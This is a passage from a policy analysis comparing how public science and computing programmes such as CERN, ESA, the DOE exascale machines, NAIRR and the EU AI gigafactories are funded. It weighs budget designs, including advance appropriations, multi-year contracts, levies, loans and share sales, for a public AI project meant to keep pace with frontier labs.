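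The loan covered about half the gap and let CERN keep paying suppliers while it saved money elsewhere. A bank could lend to CERN because it had good reason to expect the members to keep paying. The Antideficiency Act generally prevents US agencies from borrowing this way.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) first circulated protons in September 2008, three years late, partly because of faulty equipment, including problems with the system that cools the magnets. Like the Superconducting Super Collider, the LHC ran over budget and didn't get the extra money its managers wanted. But unlike the Super Collider, it couldn't be cancelled by an annual vote, so its managers had time to find savings.

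However, borrowing only lets a project spend future income sooner. CERN had to repay the loan from later contributions, which did not increase to cover it. An AI project that borrowed a full year's budget could double its spending once. Its rival might double its own spending again the next year, when the project would have only its normal budget and a debt to repay.

### Compulsory and optional money at ESA

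ESA's 23 member states must pay for its science programme and basic running costs in proportion to national income. They set the level of this funding for five years at a time by unanimous vote, so any one of them can limit an increase. Everything else, including rockets, Earth observation and human spaceflight, is optional. Each country decides which programmes to join and how much to pledge, and these pledges provide most of ESA's money.

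Ministers make these pledges at a meeting held roughly every three years. In Bremen in November 2025 they committed €22.1 billion, a record and almost exactly what the agency had requested. Germany pledged about €5.1 billion of that. At the previous meeting, in 2022, ministers committed €16.9 billion of the €18.5 billion requested. By 2025 European governments had become more worried about defence and about relying on the United States, and some of the new money is for satellites with military uses.

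Once a country joins an optional European Space Agency programme, it normally has to stay until the end of the agreed phase. It can withdraw if the expected cost rises more than 20% above the original sum, after adjusting for inflation. The commitment protects programmes from sudden changes of government, but the exception means a badly overrunning programme could lose funders when it needs more money.

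ESA aims to give each country's companies contracts in proportion to what the country pays, a rule called geographical return. If a country provides 20% of the money and its companies receive 18% of the contracts by value, its return is 0.9, and ESA will try to send it more work. The rule helps ministers defend their funding pledges at home. Critics, including Mario Draghi in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, argue that it splits work among too many companies and keeps ESA from choosing the best supplier.

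The rule would fit a joint AI project poorly. If chips make up 60% of a data centre's cost, most of the money goes to a few chip designers and their manufacturers in Asia, whichever countries paid. Members could share out only the buildings, power equipment and software work.

### Steady money, slow growth

None of the three bodies has grown nearly as fast as a leading AI lab. The figures for ITER come from the ITER Organization's accounts for 2024 and its *2021 ITER Financial Report*. The figures for Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that supplies Europe's share of ITER, come from its *Budget 2026* (2026).

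| Funding | Period | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Members' contributions to ITER, cash and parts | 2021–2024 | –5% |
| Revenue of Europe's ITER agency | 2024–2026 | 25% |
| US budget for ITER, after inflation | 2014–2024 | –1% |
| ESA's yearly budget | 2014–2024 | 7% |
| Pledges at ESA's ministerial meetings | 2022–2025 | 9% |

ITER records parts when they arrive, so its yearly totals are uneven. The US budget for ITER more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2020, which the US row doesn't show, but this mostly reversed the cuts since 2014. CERN's budget grew quickly when the organization was young and small, but has been roughly flat in real terms for decades.

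Europe's ITER agency has the fastest growth in the table, helped by the EU's seven-year spending framework, which set aside €5.61 billion for 2021 to 2027. If a public AI project and a rival started with equal spending, and the project's grew by 25% a year while the rival's doubled every year, the project would still be spending only 24% as much as the rival after three years. ESA's 9% growth is close to the 10% in the growth model, and the Bremen meeting was unusually good for ESA's funding.

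The rules that make CERN's income dependable probably also slow its growth. Because each member pays a fixed share, a large budget increase raises every member's contribution, including those of countries with budget problems at home. ESA's optional programmes are more promising for growth, because a few willing countries can raise their spending without waiting for the others. If three governments feared falling behind in AI, they could double their pledges while the other members paid the same as before. However, they would have to double them again every year, and ESA's ministers meet only about once every three years.

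ITER now has private competitors. By 2024 at least 45 companies were trying to develop commercial fusion, and they had raised more than $7.1 billion. Most expect a fusion plant to supply the grid before 2040, and ITER is due to begin deuterium–tritium operation in 2039. The companies have an incentive to make optimistic forecasts because they need to attract investors, and none has yet sold electricity from fusion. Governments provided $426 million of the more than $900 million that the companies raised in 2024, but the companies could raise money without waiting for all of ITER's members to agree.

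## Public computing programmes built for AI and science

Governments have bought supercomputers, some of them for AI. These purchases are more direct evidence of what government budgets can pay for in a public AI project than telescopes, colliders and fusion reactors, which are only analogies. But most of these programmes never aimed to match a frontier lab, so a small machine may mean either that a legislature refused to pay for a bigger one or that nobody asked for one.

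The table lists the main American, British and European programmes. For comparison, the last row shows the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Chip counts are only roughly comparable because the chips differ in age and design.

| Programme | Money | Period | Size | Announcement to operation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (US) | $35 million for an operations centre | 2026–2031 | Existing machines and donated credits | 1 year (pilot) | Pilot becoming permanent |
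| Frontier (US) | About $600 million | 2019 contract | 38,000 chips, 25 MW | 4 years | Operating |
| El Capitan (US) | About $600 million | 2019 contract | 44,000 chips, 30 MW | 5½ years | Operating |
| Aurora (US) | About $500 million | 2015 contract, later revised | 64,000 chips, 39 MW | Almost 10 years | Operating |
| Horizon (US) | $457 million, including its centre | From 2024 | 4,000 chips | Over 2 years | Open to early users |
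| Lux (US) | Part of a $1 billion partnership | From 2025 | 14th on the TOP500 list | 13 months | Operating |
| Solstice (US) | At least $6 billion, sought from investors | First 18 months | 100,000 chips | – | Planned |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | £225 million | From 2023 | 5,400 chips | 20 months | Operating |
| Edinburgh (UK) | Up to £750 million | From 2025 | – | Over 3 years (planned) | In preparation |
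| Jupiter (EU and Germany) | €500 million | From 2022 | 24,000 chips | 39 months | Operating |
| LUMI-AI (EU and Finland) | €388 million | 2026 contract | – | 2 to 3 years (planned) | On order |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | €20 billion, mostly private | From 2025 | About 100,000 chips each | – | None operating |
| New Carlisle (private) | $11 billion at first | From 2024 | 1,037 MW | 14 months (first part) | Operating and growing |

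### The National AI Research Resource

In January 2023 a task force set up by Congress proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give university researchers the computing and data that only companies could afford. It would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would go on computing and data in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart, and the organisation running NAIRR would need $55 million to $65 million a year.

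The total works out at $433 million a year, the same amount Anthropic spent on computing in 2023, so the proposal was sizeable when it came out. But the three rounds were all the same size, and by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending the six-year total in about three and a half weeks. The resource would have fallen far behind even if Congress had approved all the money on time.

Congress did not appropriate the money. NSF began a pilot in January 2024, using existing public machines and contributions from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. For fiscal 2025 the Biden administration requested $30 million for the pilot, 7% of the yearly amount in the proposal. The pilot has supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students, which suggests that many researchers can do useful work with very limited resources.

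The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent, according to GovExec (2026). NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids for an operations centre in September 2025. A year later the San Diego Supercomputer Center won the award, worth $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026). That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force wanted for running the resource. NSF says the operations centre will run a national portal and coordinate the organisations that provide computing, so the award is not meant for buying a large machine.

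In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted text that would write the resource into law. The law would authorize the resource, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

NSF has had more success with a single machine, Horizon, which opened to early users at the University of Texas in November 2026 (Yarbrough, 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*). The project went ahead even though the President refused in 2025 to release emergency money for NSF's construction account. Horizon is the most powerful academic supercomputer in the United States. Its 4,000 Nvidia chips have roughly the computing power of 10,000 H100s, or 0.6% of what OpenAI probably had at the end of 2025.

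### The exascale machines

The Energy Department's exascale programme is the best evidence that legislatures can deliver computing. An exascale computer performs at least 10^18 calculations a second, counted in the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need. The department bought three for about $1.7 billion: Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Aurora at Argonne in Illinois and El Capitan at Livermore in California. The separate Exascale Computing Project paid for software and for chip companies' early research. It ran from 2016 to 2024 and finished within its $1.8 billion budget.

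Frontier was the first supercomputer to reach exascale, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It did so in May 2022, though the target was 2021, and opened fully to researchers the next year. El Capitan was more than a year late. Both machines cost close to their announced prices.

Aurora went much less smoothly. In 2015 the department ordered a machine of 0.18 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 calculations a second) from Intel for $200 million, for delivery in 2018. Intel then dropped the chip planned for it. The department changed the order to a machine of at least one exaflop, priced at $500 million and due in 2021, but Intel's replacement chips were also late, and researchers got full access only in January 2025. The price rose 2.5-fold, but for a machine more than five times as fast, so the increase was not simply an overrun. Intel also bore some of the loss, announcing a $300 million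 charge on its federal business in 2021, which the trade press linked to Aurora.

The longest delay came from a supplier, and a private buyer of the same chips would also have waited, though it might have found another supplier sooner. Congress passed the Energy Department's budget late in every fiscal year from 2017 to 2024 except 2019, but all three machines were still built. Each cost only a small part of the department's budget, which probably made it easy to cope with an appropriation that didn't arrive until spring.

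The programme's target also stayed fixed at an exaflop from 2016 to 2022, whereas the AI frontier moves every few months. Frontier was nine times as fast as Oak Ridge's previous machine, Summit, had been at its debut four years earlier. At Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time, leading AI supercomputers become about 40 times as fast in four years. The comparison is loose because the two measures use different arithmetic, but the gap is large.

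By the time the last of the exascale machines opened, they were already behind the largest private systems for AI work. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that El Capitan, the strongest public system, had 22% of the AI performance of the largest private one in early 2025. El Capitan is very good at simulating nuclear weapons, which is the main reason the Department of Energy bought it.

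### Edinburgh, promised three times

In March 2023, the British government announced about £900 million for an exascale computer and AI research computing. In October, it chose the University of Edinburgh to host the exascale computer, which was to be 50 times as fast as Britain's existing national supercomputer, also in Edinburgh, and to start running in 2025. The university spent £31 million on a building for it.

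In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans, of which £800 million was for Edinburgh and £500 million for AI research computing. Ministers said their predecessors had announced the projects without setting money aside. Conservatives replied that the science department could have paid for them from its growing budget. Both statements could be true, since a department can intend to fund something for years before the Treasury allocates the money.

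Ten months later the same government promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, and another £1 billion to expand AI research computing twentyfold by 2030. By then AI had become central to the government's plans for economic growth, and an adviser's report had called for far more public computing. The Edinburgh supercomputer is now due in 2027.

Ministers with a large majority dropped the project without needing a vote, and then brought it back. Neither late budgets nor a hostile legislature played any part in this reversal.

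Isambard-AI in Bristol was further along when Labour took office. The previous government announced £225 million for it in November 2023, a first section was running by the following spring, and the full machine opened in July 2025. Twenty months from announcement to opening is quick for a public project. But Isambard-AI has only about 5,400 chips, while in 2024 xAI installed 100,000 in four months at its Colossus data centre in Memphis.

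The delay harmed scientists less than it would harm a frontier project. They lost time, but if chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, £750 million spent ten months later buys about 17% more computing than the original £800 million would have bought.

### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The European Union has programmes for AI factories and AI gigafactories. An AI factory is a public supercomputer with staff who help researchers and small companies use it. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers together, had chosen 19 AI factories by October 2025. A gigafactory would be far larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips for training frontier models, and companies would pay for most of it.

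The AI factories rely on money voted in government budgets, and some already have machines. Jupiter, Europe's first exascale computer, opened at Jülich in Germany in September 2025. EuroHPC paid half of its €500 million cost and German governments paid the rest. The Finnish site has moved at the usual pace. EuroHPC chose it in December 2024 and awarded the main contract for its new machine, LUMI-AI, to the French company Bull about twenty months later (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). *LUMI AI Factory* (Rißka) gives the price as €387.8 million and the planned start as 2027.

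In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for four or five gigafactories. The figure was a target for public and private money combined, and no parliament had approved that sum. EuroHPC could not support such projects until January 2026, when member governments changed its founding law. The EU may now pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the participating states must contribute at least as much as the EU does.

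If those shares applied to the whole €20 billion and the states paid only the minimum, the EU would provide €3.4 billion, the states another €3.4 billion and companies €13.2 billion. By June 2025, 76 groups of companies and other bidders had proposed sites, so companies were interested, at least in principle. Any larger EU contribution depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034.

The EU's gigafactory programme is the only one whose aims were close to the frontier when it was announced. A gigafactory full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would equal about 250,000 H100s. The world's largest data centre had the equivalent of 200,000 in February 2025. By June the record was 300,000, and it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, it nearly tripled in the eleven months the EU took to change its law. Even without that delay, 250,000 would be only a quarter of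 what Reddel and Pataki thought a competitive European institute needed by 2026.

### Who pays for the Genesis Mission

The US government has gone further than Europe in asking companies to supply the money. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Officials compared it with the Manhattan Project, but its budget is far smaller.

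The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Senate appropriators proposed capping funding for Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, told Wilkinson that funding limits its scale and that he had no higher priority than persuading Congress.

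About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in July 2026 along with the first 278 research projects, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). Congress has not voted a new sum of that size, so much of the money presumably comes from existing budgets. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, but flat budget totals make the suspicion hard to avoid.

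Companies have promised the other sum, $2.5 billion, mostly in computing time and use of their models. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, puts Nvidia's contribution at $1 billion, AMD's at $500 million and OpenAI's at $200 million. These contributions are not cash, and a company that values its credits at list price gives up less than the stated sum, particularly if some of its chips would otherwise be idle. Microsoft's $60 million includes $40 million of credits spread over three years, or about $13 million a year, which Burt calls a drop in the bucket.

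US Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the government would neither design nor build "the new biggest machines," in remarks published by GovCIO Media. For two supercomputers at Oak Ridge, Lux and the later Discovery, the Department of Energy hosts the machines, the companies provide them and the capital, and the two sides share the computing power, according to Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025). The department describes the partnership's $1 billion as a combination of public and private investment, so taxpayers are paying for some of it.

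Lux is the most favourable example of the model so far. The partners announced it in October 2025 and expected it to run within six months. It opened after about thirteen months, in late November 2026 (Amir 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*), and entered the world ranking that month at number 14 (Roach 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). That is still less than a third of the time Frontier needed, partly because AMD was already selling the chips for Lux, whereas Frontier's did not exist when Oak Ridge ordered them.

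The larger machines have been slower to appear. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) promised two at Argonne: Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell chips, for delivery in 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000. Both were still in planning in mid-2026, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems*.

In July 2026 Argonne began looking for companies to build, operate and finance a national supercomputing centre. The planned centre has the same site, chip supplier and number of chips as Solstice, so it is probably the same plan under a new name. The first phase needs at least $6 billion of private investment within 18 months, and the laboratory wants largely to avoid using taxpayers' money (Washington Technology, *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center*, 2026). Nine months after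 Solstice was announced, it was still unclear who would pay for the country's biggest public AI machine.

### Does a partnership solve the funding problem?

A partnership lets investors put up $6 billion without waiting for Congress, but they expect something in return. An executive quoted in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) said the investment comes first and then "the revenue will flow".

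If the equipment lasts five years and Argonne's investors want a return of 10% a year on $6 billion, they would need to collect roughly $1.6 billion a year, not counting the cost of electricity or staff. If government scientists used half of the machine and paid their share, they would owe nearly $800 million a year, well above the Senate's proposed ceiling for everything in the Genesis Mission.

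Other organisations could pay for computing instead of the government. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the laboratory wants to hear from organisations that would use, co-fund or reserve capacity. The centre's size would then depend on how much computing it could sell, and the contract would set the scientists' share. CASC (2026), a coalition of academic computing centres, warned Argonne that even a very good machine will serve the country badly if the process for getting access is slow or opaque.

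The companies might also accept a loss in exchange for goodwill in Washington or access to the laboratories' data and scientists. This seems plausible for a few hundred million dollars, but less so for $6 billion, and even less so for a replacement every two or three years. It would also be awkward for a project meant to study frontier labs critically, or to compete with them, to rely on computing they donated.

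Partnerships therefore mostly replace the risk that Congress votes too little money with the risk that investors lose interest. The public still eventually pays for its share, unless it accepts a small one.

### The largest private data centres

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment in November 2026. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has about 824. About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Each site can run many jobs at once and is not necessarily devoted to training one model.

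The uncertainty has little effect on the comparison with public machines. Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan together drew about 94 megawatts in benchmark tests, 9% of New Carlisle's capacity. A finished Solstice would need perhaps 180 megawatts, based on about 130 kilowatts for each rack of 72 Blackwell chips. That is about a sixth of New Carlisle's current capacity, which should nearly double by 2028. By then Microsoft plans to have 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin.

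### Modest requests or small budgets?

The Genesis request allows a crude split between the two explanations. The White House asked for $1.2 billion, about 21 times less than the $25 billion needed to match OpenAI's research computing in 2026, and the Senate draft cut the request by a further factor of 2.6. The size of the request therefore explains most of the gap, even though Congress cut it by more than half. (The $1.2 billion was not all for computing, which makes the request look more modest still.)

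The exascale laboratories asked for three machines and got them. NAIRR's planners wanted a steady sum for academics but received a small fraction of it, so Congress was the tighter constraint. Edinburgh lost funding because of a change of government, but money returned within a year. The gigafactories were planned to match the frontier of early 2025, but have fallen behind it because new rules and private financing took time.

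The budget process may itself keep requests modest. Agencies know roughly what OMB and Congress will accept, and an official who asked for $25 billion would risk looking foolish and losing the $1 billion that was within reach. So far, no government in the United States, Britain or the EU has asked for a frontier-sized AI budget, so no legislature there has refused one. The exascale record suggests that a legislature could pay for one large cluster of fixed size, perhaps a year or two late. None of these programmes has tested whether it would pay for a bigger one the following year.

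## Funding designs between annual votes and product sales

Annual votes slow a public project down, but they also give elected representatives a regular chance to stop it or change its direction. This control matters more for a project that might be dangerous than for a telescope.

### What annual votes are good for

The US Constitution bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 26 (1787) that this limit would force Congress to reconsider regularly, and in public, whether to keep a standing army. The same reasoning could apply to a public AI project, which might build something that a later government could misuse.

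If the House, the Senate and the President disagree about continuing a project that needs a new appropriation every year, it stops unless two-thirds of both chambers overrule the President. A project with permanent funding would continue despite the disagreement. In 1993 the House wanted to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider and the Senate wanted to keep it. With permanent funding, the project would have continued. People who fear an unsafe AI project carrying on more than they fear losing a race should therefore prefer annual votes, and those with the opposite priority should prefer permanent funding.

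A legislature can also pay for safety research that no customer would buy. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI companies mostly copy each other's strategies and neglect riskier ways of making AI trustworthy. The report, written for the Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European institute that would pursue three to ten neglected approaches at once, such as systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour. It also notes that OpenAI failed to give one of its safety teams the computing it had publicly promised, because the company considered work on new capabilities more urgent.

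Sales pay for some safety work because businesses want reliable models. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the think tank's follow-up report, cites a Deloitte finding that organisations that trust AI are 26% more likely to adopt it. But a customer has little reason to pay for research on risks that fall mainly on other people. A project without customers can delay a model, or spend years on a method that might fail, without losing income.

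### What they get in the way of

Public funding also creates short-term pressures, because officials who defend a budget every year need results to show and legislators bargain over where the money goes. Juijn and colleagues argue that political compromises have scattered Europe's AI spending. In one programme, 16 countries shared less than €100 million to train language models. The EU sets spending limits for seven years at a time, but this did not prevent the bargaining.

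Suppliers are also reluctant to invest for a customer whose budget might disappear. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2025), a weapons maker with yearly contracts may not be confident enough to train workers or expand a factory, or may fail to persuade its parent company to pay for these investments. A chip maker deciding whether to reserve production for a public project would have the same worry.

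### Voting the money a year ahead

Congress funds veterans' health care through advance appropriations so that a late budget or a shutdown does not interrupt treatment. It authorized these appropriations in 2009 and later extended them to disability payments, pensions and other benefits. In November 2025 it approved $393.69 billion for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Veterans Affairs FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). That money became available on 1 October 2026, when NASA and NSF began the fiscal year on stopgap funding.

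The drawback is that the estimates are old by the time the money arrives. The Department of Veterans Affairs prepared its fiscal 2027 figures between May and July 2024, using data from 2023. In July 2024 it warned Congress that it was $2.88 billion short for that year's benefits. Congress provided the money, but the department turned out not to need it.

Such errors are small for a department that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year and whose costs change gradually, but they could ruin the plans of an AI project whose costs tripled in a year instead of doubling as planners had expected.

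Congress can also take the money back. It had voted $75.0 billion in advance for veterans' medical services in fiscal 2026, then cancelled $15.9 billion (21%) six weeks after the year began. The cancellation appears in the budget records in OpenOMB's *Medical Services*.

The department's discretionary funding, which excludes mandatory benefits, has grown slowly, from $18.0 billion in 1995 to $135.2 billion in 2025, or 7% a year. The advance sum for health care can even fall. It was $131.4 billion for fiscal 2026, and the House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-161* recommended $122.3 billion for 2027. A later House bill includes $138.2 billion for 2028, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

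Voting budgets a year ahead allows faster growth, because Congress could double the budget in such a vote. An AI project funded this way could sign its chip contract in October instead of May, and it would need no customers.

### Contracts that last several years

A multi-year contract gives the supplier more certainty without giving the agency any more money. The Pentagon normally signs a new contract for each year's weapons. With Congress's permission, it can sign one contract for two to five years, but Congress must still appropriate the money annually. If Congress stops paying, the Pentagon has to renegotiate, suspend or end the contract. It may also owe the supplier a penalty for investments already made, which discourages Congress from cancelling.

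Multiyear weapons contracts are often estimated to save 5% to 10%, though nobody can observe what the same weapons would have cost under yearly contracts. The Congressional Research Service warns that multiyear contracts make it harder to cut spending later, and that the cuts may then fall on programmes without them.

The Patriot missile defence system is a large current example. A contract for fiscal 2024 to 2026 covers 1,970 interceptors for $9.8 billion, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army awards $9.8 billion contract, enhancing readiness and lethality*. The Army has since signed a seven-year agreement for 2026 to 2032, with a ceiling of $58.6 billion. If the Army uses the full amount, average yearly spending will be 2.6 times as high as under the earlier contract, which is growth of about 26% a year between the midpoints of the two contracts.

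The Army committed no money when it signed the seven-year agreement, so the ceiling is only a limit on what it may spend. Army Recognition calculates that foreign customers provided about 94% of the $4.76 billion that the Army committed in an earlier order for the same missile in 2026. For fiscal 2026, Congress approved multi-year contracts for eight munitions, fewer than the Pentagon had requested, according to Defense Daily's *Appropriators Fund More Multi-Years For Munitions*.

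AI chips fit the rules badly because the law requires a stable design. Suppose a project spends the same amount on chips each year for five years. If it signs a five-year contract that fixes the design and gives a 10% discount, it gets 5.6 times the computing that one year's budget buys at the start. If it instead buys the newest chips each year without a discount, and chips become 30% more cost-effective annually, it gets 9.0 times. The five-year contract therefore provides over a third less computing.

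Congress has a looser option than standard multi-year contracts, called block buy contracting. It invented this option for the first four Virginia-class submarines, before the Navy had started building any of them. No permanent law governs block buy contracts, so a project could use one to reserve chips that a company has yet to design. But these contracts are less likely to include cancellation penalties, so they reassure suppliers less. Standard multi-year contracts would suit the parts of a data centre that change more slowly, such as transformers and cooling equipment.

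### Money outside the yearly decision

Mandatory spending follows rules in permanent law. For example, the government owes Social Security pensions to everyone who qualifies, and the appropriations committees don't set the total each year.

The Toxic Exposures Fund, which Congress created in August 2022, shows how fast mandatory funding can grow. It pays mainly for the care of veterans exposed to burn pits and other hazards.

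| Fiscal year | Money provided | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.5 billion | – |
| 2023 | $5.0 billion | 10-fold |
| 2024 | $20.3 billion | 4.1-fold |
| 2025 | $30.5 billion | 1.5-fold |
| 2026 | $52.7 billion | 1.7-fold |

The first year lasted only seven weeks, but even from 2023 to 2026 the fund more than doubled each year on average. A public AI project whose funding grew this fast would have kept pace with a rival that doubled its spending every year.

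However, the fund partly replaced other money. When Congress raised it by $22.2 billion in 2026, it also cancelled the $15.9 billion for medical services. Congress still set the fund's amount each year, and it refused to approve $51.7 billion in advance for 2027. The fund's growth is therefore stronger evidence of the popularity of veterans' care, and of the appeal of moving costs to a different part of the budget, than of the effect of mandatory funding itself.

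A trust fund with its own tax can free a programme from competing for money each year, but its income depends on the tax. The US Highway Trust Fund relies mainly on a fuel tax that Congress has left at 18.4 cents a gallon for petrol since 1993. The tax no longer covers the fund's spending, so Congress has had to top up the fund from general revenue since 2008.

A tax on AI sales, by contrast, would make the project's income grow as fast as the industry's. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run-rate revenue of $105 billion in August 2026. A 5% levy on that would raise about $5 billion a year, and it would take 24% to match the roughly $25 billion that OpenAI may spend on research computing in 2026. As long as labs' computing spending grew in line with their sales, b would equal g in the growth formula, and the project would keep a constant share.

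The tax would solve the growth problem without requiring the project to sell anything, although the project's funding would still depend on other companies' customers. It would also give the project a financial interest in the success of the companies it was meant to check or compete with. Congress could repeal the tax or spend the money on something else, and the companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for repeal.

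### Fees and loans

The US Patent and Trademark Office pays for its work with fees from applicants. Congress still limits how much the office can spend, and between the early 1990s and 2011 Congress withheld roughly $1 billion of its fees. A 2011 law reserved surplus fees for the office but left Congress in charge of releasing them. The office used saved fees to stay open through the long government shutdown of 2018–19.

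Its budget doubled from about $2.1 billion in fiscal 2011 to $4.2 billion in fiscal 2024, or a little over 5% a year. Fees for AI services could grow much faster, but they would amount to product revenue, so the project would have to win customers from the companies.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity company that serves about 10 million people, borrows against its income. A 1959 law let it sell bonds and required it to charge enough for power to cover its costs and debts. Congress first limited its debt to $750 million and had raised the limit to $30 billion by 1979, an average increase of 20% a year. The limit has not changed since.

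TVA borrowed to build ahead of demand, much as AI companies do now. It planned 17 nuclear reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, but electricity demand grew far more slowly than it forecast, and it eventually completed only seven. Its customers spent decades paying for the unfinished ones. The President can also interfere with TVA without changing its funding. In 2025 President Trump dismissed several directors, which left the board without a quorum for months.

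An AI project could borrow much less than a power company with the same income, because its equipment wears out sooner and lenders want to be repaid before then. At 5% interest, a surplus of $5 billion a year could repay a $91 billion loan over 50 years, the term of some TVA bonds. Over four years, a typical life for AI chips, the same surplus could repay only about $18 billion.

| Method | Example and sum | Growth in the example | Who can stop it | Needs paying customers? |
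|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance appropriation | Veterans' care and benefits, $394 billion for 2027 | 7% a year (excluding mandatory benefits) | Congress, with a new law | No |
| Multi-year procurement | Patriot interceptors, up to $58.6 billion | 26% a year | Congress, by not funding a year, or the Pentagon | No, but foreign buyers help |
| Mandatory money | Toxic Exposures Fund, $52.7 billion in 2026 | More than doubled yearly, 2023–2026 | Congress | No |
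| User fees | Patent office, $4.2 billion in 2024 | 5% a year | Congress or customers | Yes |
| Borrowing against income | TVA, debt limit of $30 billion | 20% a year to 1979, then none | Congress, lenders or customers | Yes |

### A European institute

The Centre for Future Generations wants €30 billion to €35 billion for the first three years of a European AI institute. Juijn and colleagues' detailed estimate comes to €31.5 billion, of which €24.5 billion would pay for buildings, 200,000 Nvidia superchips and the network connecting the chips. The rest includes €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, an average of €500,000 a year each.

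They consider it unrealistic to cut other EU programmes to find this money, so they suggest that member states borrow it jointly, as the states did with more than €700 billion during the COVID-19 pandemic. They acknowledge that the loan would need a repayment plan, and so the institute would have to pay for itself. It could sell licences and charge for access to its models.

If the EU borrowed €31.5 billion at 3% interest and repaid it over 20 years, it would pay €2.1 billion a year. But the chips would last only about four years, so taxpayers could still be paying for the first set after the institute had replaced it several times. Repaying the loan within four years would cost €8.5 billion a year, which would be a lot for a new institute to earn from its models.

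Petropoulos and colleagues propose relying less on sales. They want most of the initial money to come from firm commitments by the EU, national governments and private partners, because the institute could not otherwise hire or make long-term plans with confidence. Companies could also fund specific research programmes. The institute would earn extra income by renting out spare computing and licensing its models, but it should budget cautiously because this income is hard to predict. Under the licensing plan, other companies would run the models for customers and bear the cost of doing so.

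Neither report solves the problem of how to make the budget grow. €31.5 billion over three years is €10.5 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. Petropoulos and colleagues say €35 billion would pay for only the first round of programmes, and call for long-term commitments like those of CERN's members. Such commitments would protect the institute from cancellation, but they have not made CERN's budget grow.

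The institute would have less need to match the labs if it followed Juijn and colleagues' advice not to compete with American companies using those companies' current methods. But they still want it to have computing power comparable to the leading companies', partly to attract researchers. They also argue that a small investment could be worth almost nothing, because most customers would choose a better model from someone else. This argument applies less to safety research, which can be useful even if nobody buys the institute's models.

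### Selling shares to governments and companies

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an international project that would sell shares. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built a global satellite network. He calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

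The United States would hold 52% of the shares. Eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals, to help finance successive training runs. Investors would share the profits, and countries outside the project could pay for access to some of its models.

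The staged sales work only if the shares keep gaining value. Suppose the project sells the 23% in four equal parts, and each sale pays for a training run that costs three times as much as the last. If the first run costs $10 billion, the fourth costs $270 billion. Buyers would have to value the whole project at $174 billion in the first sale and $4.7 trillion in the fourth, which they would do only if they expected enormous profits.

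After the fourth sale, the project would have no more shares to sell under this plan. If it issued new ones, the United States would have to buy 52% of them to keep its majority. The US government needs an appropriation to buy shares, so the largest investor's money would still depend on votes in Congress.

MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends, and he thinks investing that much in a single project might be politically quite difficult. If all the paying shareholders contributed in proportion to their shares, the US government would owe about $580 billion of the total.

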